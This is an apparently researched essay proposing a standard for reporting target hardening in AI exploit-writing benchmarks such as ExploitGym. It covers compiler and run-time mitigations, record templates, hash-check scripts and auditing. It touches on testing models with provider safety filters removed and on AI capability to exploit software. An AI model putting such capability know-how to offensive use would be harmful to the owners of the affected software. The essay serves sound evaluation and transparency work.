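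Each STREAM criterion has a minimum level and a higher level for full credit, so that an evaluator with little time can still publish something useful. The hardening record has required and optional fields for the same reason.

STREAM gives credit only for information in the same document as the score, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the benchmark's own paper. ExploitGym shows why this rule makes sense. Its paper states that the mitigations were off in the main runs, but two later system cards with ExploitGym scores don't give the setting. For hardening, a reasonable compromise is to put the main settings next to the score and link to the long per-target files.

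McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose and justify any change to a benchmark's recommended method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of what such a change can hide. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did nothing wrong, since SecureBio published its recommendation later, but anyone who saw only the first result would have thought that o3 was no better than o1. ExploitGym had a milder form of this problem, since Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller on unprotected targets than on protected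 ones.

### The target and its build

The record starts with the program's name, its version or source commit, and the SHA-256 hash of the file that contains the bug. The hash is necessary because one version of the source can be built with many different settings. If the bug is in a library, the evaluator should record the hash and settings of both the library and the main program.

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Cito, 2025) already reviews the composition and provenance of test targets, along with metrics and sample sizes. How a target was compiled is arguably part of its provenance.

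Evaluators must report the compiler's name and version and whether the build contains a sanitizer. A sanitizer left in by mistake can bring a score close to zero, and readers would attribute the low score to the model. The compiler version matters because evaluators often can't use the original one. To compile old programs for ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had to deal with missing dependencies, incompatible compilers and outdated build files, so some of their targets may have different hardening defaults from the projects' released builds.

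Complete command lines are optional, because a large project can have thousands of them.

For NX, PIE, RELRO, canaries, FORTIFY and CFI, the record includes the level or type if the setting has one. "RELRO on" could mean partial or full, and "CFI on" could mean Clang's checks or Intel's. The canary and FORTIFY levels must come from the build settings because a scan of the finished file doesn't reliably show them. These two levels are the most useful fields for an evaluator to report, since outsiders may have no other way to learn them.

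Readers would learn even more from knowing whether the faulty function itself has a canary and whether the faulty call has a FORTIFY check. These fields are optional only because filling them in requires identifying the function and disassembling the program.

For V8 targets, the report also needs to include the V8 version and the state of the heap sandbox. For kernel targets, it needs to include address randomisation, limits on user namespaces and the complete build configuration. A short list of kernel settings would miss options such as `CONFIG_MEMCG_KMEM`, which affected an exploit in KEX-bench.

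### The machine that runs the test

The evaluator has to read the run-time fields on the machine that runs the target. These fields are ASLR, the kernel and C library versions, any sandbox or system-call filter, and whether the process uses a shadow stack.

Shadow stack support can differ between machines, so a benchmark run on several kinds of machine needs a reading from each kind. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on two types of Google Cloud machine and on a server with AMD processors.

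The record should also state what happens after a crash, since ASLR is a weaker defence when an agent can reset the target and guess again, as it can in ExploitGym.

### Departures from the default

Evaluators change targets for good reasons, and the record should list each change with its reason. Wang and colleagues removed V8's built-in functions for reading files and running commands, which makes the test more meaningful by closing a shortcut. Turning off the heap sandbox makes the test easier. Recording the reasons helps readers tell these two kinds of change apart.

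"Default" needs a definition because it could mean the project's own release, a Linux distribution's package, or a build made with the evaluator's compiler and no options set. The project's release is usually the best choice because it is closest to what people run. If the evaluator compares with something else, the evaluator should name it in the record.

OpenSSF's guide is useful as a second baseline. For a program on a 64-bit PC, its September 2025 version recommends strong canaries, FORTIFY at level 3, full RELRO, PIE, a non-executable stack and the compiler option for shadow stack support. An evaluator could write "OpenSSF 2025-09 baseline, except FORTIFY off" instead of listing every setting. Perhaps few real programs meet this baseline, so it can't replace a comparison with the actual release.

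The baseline also makes some differences easier to notice. For example, if ExploitGym's protected programs have only basic canaries, they fall short of the level OpenSSF recommends.

OpenSSF's *Compiler Hardening Guides* page offers a script that turns the guide's tables into JSON, so a program could do the comparison. According to Aldur's *OpenSSF Compiler Hardening Guide Compliance Analysis*, the scanner Aldur covers all 17 of the guide's run-time recommendations by examining compiled files. "Covers" may mean only that the scanner finds some evidence for each recommendation, because the FORTIFY level is hard to read from a compiled file.

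### The score and the model's safeguards

Every published number, including those in abstracts, charts and press releases, needs a label for the configuration that produced it. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "157" or "45" can't tell which configuration it came from, even if the paper carefully describes both.

The hardening record lists model safeguards on their own line, separate from the target's settings. Under STREAM (McCaslin et al.), developers must state which safeguards were active and should ideally test with and without them. STREAM calls these safeguards "safety mitigations", but the hardening record uses "mitigation" only for the target.

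"Safeguards off" can also be too vague. The programmes that gave Wang and colleagues access removed the providers' content filters but not any refusals the models had learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 23 times. A better line would be "provider's filters off, trained refusals possible".

Finally, the record names the scanning tool, its version and the date of the scan, because tools disagree on unusual files.

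| Part of the record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Name, version or commit, file hash | Digest of the container image |
| Build | Compiler and version, any sanitizer | Full command lines, including those for bundled libraries |
| Ordinary program | NX, PIE, RELRO level, canary level, FORTIFY level, CFI type | Canary in the faulty function, FORTIFY check on the faulty call |
| V8 | The fields for ordinary programs, V8 version, heap sandbox | Full build settings |
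| Kernel | Address randomisation, user-namespace limits, build configuration | Notes on unusual options |
| Run time | ASLR, kernel and C library versions, active shadow stack, sandbox or filter, behaviour after a crash | Processor model, full filter policy |
| Departures | Each change from the named default, with a reason | Score without the change |
| Score | Configuration behind each number | Results for other configurations |
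| Evidence | Tool, version, date | Raw output |
| Model | Safeguards on or off, by type | Number of refusals or blocked attempts |

A field can also have the value "n/a" or "unknown". "Unknown" means somebody looked and couldn't tell, for example because the file was stripped. An empty field means nobody has reported a value.

### A caption, a table and a file

Readers need different amounts of detail, so the record has three forms. The shortest is a phrase for a chart's caption. For Claude Mythos Preview's main ExploitGym score, it could be:

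> The model succeeded on 157 of 898 targets, with one two-hour attempt at each. All switchable exploit mitigations were off (canaries, PIE, ASLR, V8 heap sandbox, kernel address randomisation, user-namespace limits), as were the provider's model safeguards. Other settings are not stated.

If a caption has to be shorter, "targets' main defences off, model safeguards off" would still prevent the most serious misreadings.

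The caption also states the type of limit, such as turns or time. Lee and Brumley cap the number of turns in ExploitBench because a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly. They point out that in ExploitGym, the number of turns varied roughly eightfold between models under the same two-hour limit.

The second form is a table for the whole benchmark. The example below uses only the text of the ExploitGym paper. An arrow separates the main run from the re-run with mitigations on, and a line marks a blank entry.

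| Field | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 520 | 185 | 193 |
| File hashes | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Compiler and version | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Sanitizers | Off | ____ | ____ |
| Stack canary | Off → on, `-fstack-protector` | ____ | ____ |
| PIE | Off → on | ____ | n/a |
| NX | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| RELRO | ____ | ____ | n/a |
| FORTIFY | ____ | ____ | ____ |
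| CFI | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| ASLR | Off → on | Off → on | ____ |
| V8 heap sandbox | n/a | Off → on | n/a |
| Kernel address randomisation | n/a | n/a | Off → on |
| User-namespace limits | n/a | n/a | Off → on |
| Active shadow stack | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Kernel and C library versions | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Sandbox or filter | Unprivileged user in a container | Unprivileged user in a container | nsjail inside a virtual machine |
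| After a crash | Agent can reset the target | Agent can reset the target | Agent can reset the target |
| Other departures | Sanitizers removed to allow exploitation | File and command functions removed to prevent shortcuts | ____ |
| Scanning tool, version and date | ____ | ____ | ____ |
| Model safeguards | Provider's filters off | Provider's filters off | Provider's filters off |

Wang and colleagues could probably fill in most of the blanks from their own builds, without rerunning a model. For a benchmark with mixed settings, the cells would hold counts such as "on in 15 of 25".

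The third form is a file for each build of each target. This one describes an unprotected build of an ordinary ExploitGym program, with `null` for each blank:

```json
{
  "id": "exploitgym/TASK/mitigations-off",
  "target": {
    "name": null,
    "version": null,
    "sha256": null
  },
  "build": {
    "compiler": null,
    "sanitizers": "off"
  },
  "file": {
    "nx": null,
    "pie": "off",
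    "relro": null,
    "canary": "off",
    "fortify": null,
    "cfi": null
  },
  "runtime": {
    "aslr": "off",
    "kernel": null,
    "libc": null,
    "shadow_stack": null,
    "sandbox": "container, unprivileged user",
    "after_crash": "agent can reset the target"
  },
  "departures": [
    {
      "default": "OSS-Fuzz build",
      "change": "sanitizers removed",
      "reason": "they stop the program at the first memory error"
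    },
    {
      "default": null,
      "change": "canaries, PIE and ASLR off",
      "reason": "comparison with a protected build"
    }
  ],
  "evidence": {
    "tool": null,
    "tool_version": null,
    "date": null
  }
}
```

The name and version are blank only because `TASK` stands for any of the 520 programs. The default for the second departure is blank because the paper doesn't state which of these defences each project normally uses.

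The model's safeguards belong with the score, not in this file, because evaluators can test the model on the same build with safeguards on or off. The score refers to the build by its `id`.

### Who fills in the fields

The obvious objection to a reporting standard is that it adds work. Developers often test models under severe time pressure before a release, and a benchmark can have hundreds of targets. Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) that forms and checklists duplicate work and that evaluators have historically not adopted them. They instead built a system that collects existing data, and applied it to about 100,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside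 parties filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

Filling in 898 records by hand would probably be too much work, so scripts should write most of each record. During the build, a script can save the hash, the compiler version and the output of checksec. A small wrapper around the compiler can log the options passed to it, which is easier than reading the build scripts of 161 projects. When the target starts, another script can save the run-time settings. The evaluator then only has to write the caption and the reasons for any departures.

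The first benchmark to follow this standard will need more work, particularly to find the right file for each bug. After that, a developer who runs an existing benchmark can reuse the target files and add only the run-time settings, the score label and the safeguards.

Reuel and colleagues don't require a complete record, because even a partial one makes results easier to compare. The hardening standard should also accept partial records. Their system gets its test-run data from a shared format called Every Eval Ever, which already has converters for several common testing tools. If that format had a field for the `id` of the target build, developers wouldn't need a separate system for reporting hardening.

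### Private targets

Evaluators who keep their targets secret, as Irregular does, can still publish counts, such as how many targets have canaries, PIE or both. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI on a collection that included nonpublic vulnerabilities. It withheld the private targets, exploit instructions and patches, but released anonymised outcomes and analyses of the totals. A table of hardening counts would reveal less than that release did.

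With very few targets, even counts can identify a program. Under STREAM, the developer in such cases gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the published report that it received them. For a hardening record, that party could scan the targets and confirm that the caption is correct.

File hashes need more care. A hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, but if the target is a public build, anyone can hash likely candidates and look for a match. The evaluator can publish one hash for the whole list instead, after adding a long random string:

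```
cat hashes.txt secret.txt | sha256sum
```

Outsiders can't test their guesses without the secret string. If a dispute arises, the evaluator can show both files to an independent party, who can confirm that the list of targets has not changed.

Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example from a private test. This would also work well for target hardening, because one retired target with a complete record would show readers what an evaluator means by "hardened".

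### Would a record help attackers?

For most benchmarks, the risk of publishing the record is very small. The record describes a test build, and anyone who has a program can already read most of its settings with a free tool. Wang and colleagues included only bugs that the software's developers had already fixed.

The risk is larger when a test finds a new bug in software that people use. A record that named the faulty function and stated that it had no canary could help an attacker find and exploit the bug. The evaluator should withhold those details until a fix is available. Wang and colleagues have a similar policy of withholding details of any new bugs their tests reveal until there is a patch or the standard 90 days have passed. The general settings can usually still go in the caption, since "canaries and ASLR on" doesn't point to any particular bug.

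If outsiders can't download a program, for example because it runs on a company's own servers, its settings may really be secret. In that case, reporting counts or having an independent check would be better than publishing a full record.

### When somebody rebuilds the images

A record can become wrong when somebody rebuilds a container with a newer compiler or C library. Lee and Brumley write that this kind of drift caused problems for CyberGym.

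Drift can change scores considerably. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Websites had changed since its release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowering one agent's measured performance there by 28 percentage points. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist therefore includes freezing the environment at release. It also includes specifying the versions of the tools agents use.

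The hardening record takes over both ideas, so a rebuilt target with a different hash needs a new record. The old one should stay online because published scores still refer to it. Before each run, a script can check that the target is the one in the record:

```
want=$(jq -r .target.sha256 record.json)
have=$(sha256sum target | cut -d' ' -f1)
[ "$want" = "$have" ] || exit 1
```

This check detects a changed file but not a changed host, so the script should also compare the run-time settings. Setting every hardening option explicitly, as OpenSSF advises, reduces drift.

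### Checking a published record

A standard can also fail because people fill it in carelessly or ignore it. Research on fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs, is a discouraging precedent. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 papers, found problems in every one, and published guidelines that became influential.

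Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 newer papers and found "a surprising disregard" of the guidelines on statistical tests and systematic errors. Klees and colleagues had recommended running enough trials and used 30 themselves, but later researchers took this to mean anything from three to 20. Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers and couldn't fully support their claims.

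"A sufficient number" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in STREAM by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. Most fields in the hardening record go further, because a reader with the target can check them with a command. For example, "RELRO: full" is a good field because it is either right or wrong, unlike an answer to "Were the targets realistically hardened?"

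The list also has to stay short. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks, and none met every item on reporting.

Somebody still has to do the checking. The easiest check is whether the summary table agrees with the files. For canaries, this command counts the values in each configuration:

```
jq -r '[(.id | split("/") | last), .file.canary] | @tsv' \
    records/*.json | sort | uniq -c
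```

Next, the auditor can download some of the targets, compare their hashes and repeat the scans with the same version of the tool. A random sample is usually enough. If a share `e` of the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in `n` random records would be about:

```
(1 − e)^n
```

If 5% of the records are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 60 contains no errors is 0.046. An auditor who checks 60 records and finds no errors can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the records are wrong. Checking that many is manageable even for a benchmark the size of ExploitGym.

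The run-time fields are harder to check because an outsider can't inspect the evaluator's machine as it was during the test. Saved logs and the exploits can help. If an exploit uses the same library address in every run, ASLR was probably off, even if it was recorded as on.

Academic conferences could add these checks to their existing artifact evaluation, in which independent reviewers examine the code and data behind a paper. Schloegel and colleagues counted 173 fuzzing papers that could have gone through it, of which 66 (38%) earned at least one badge. The process is voluntary and many researchers skip it, but participation is rising. Benchmark maintainers could more simply refuse to list a score on their leaderboard until the submitter names the configuration.

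Governments could also ask developers for the record of hardening settings. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A duty to run such tests doesn't by itself oblige a developer to state whether ASLR was on. Neither would a law, in California or elsewhere, that required developers to publish results without defining what a result must include. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, according to Executive Gov. Guidance like this is probably a better place for the list of fields than a law, because the list will have to change as new defences appear.
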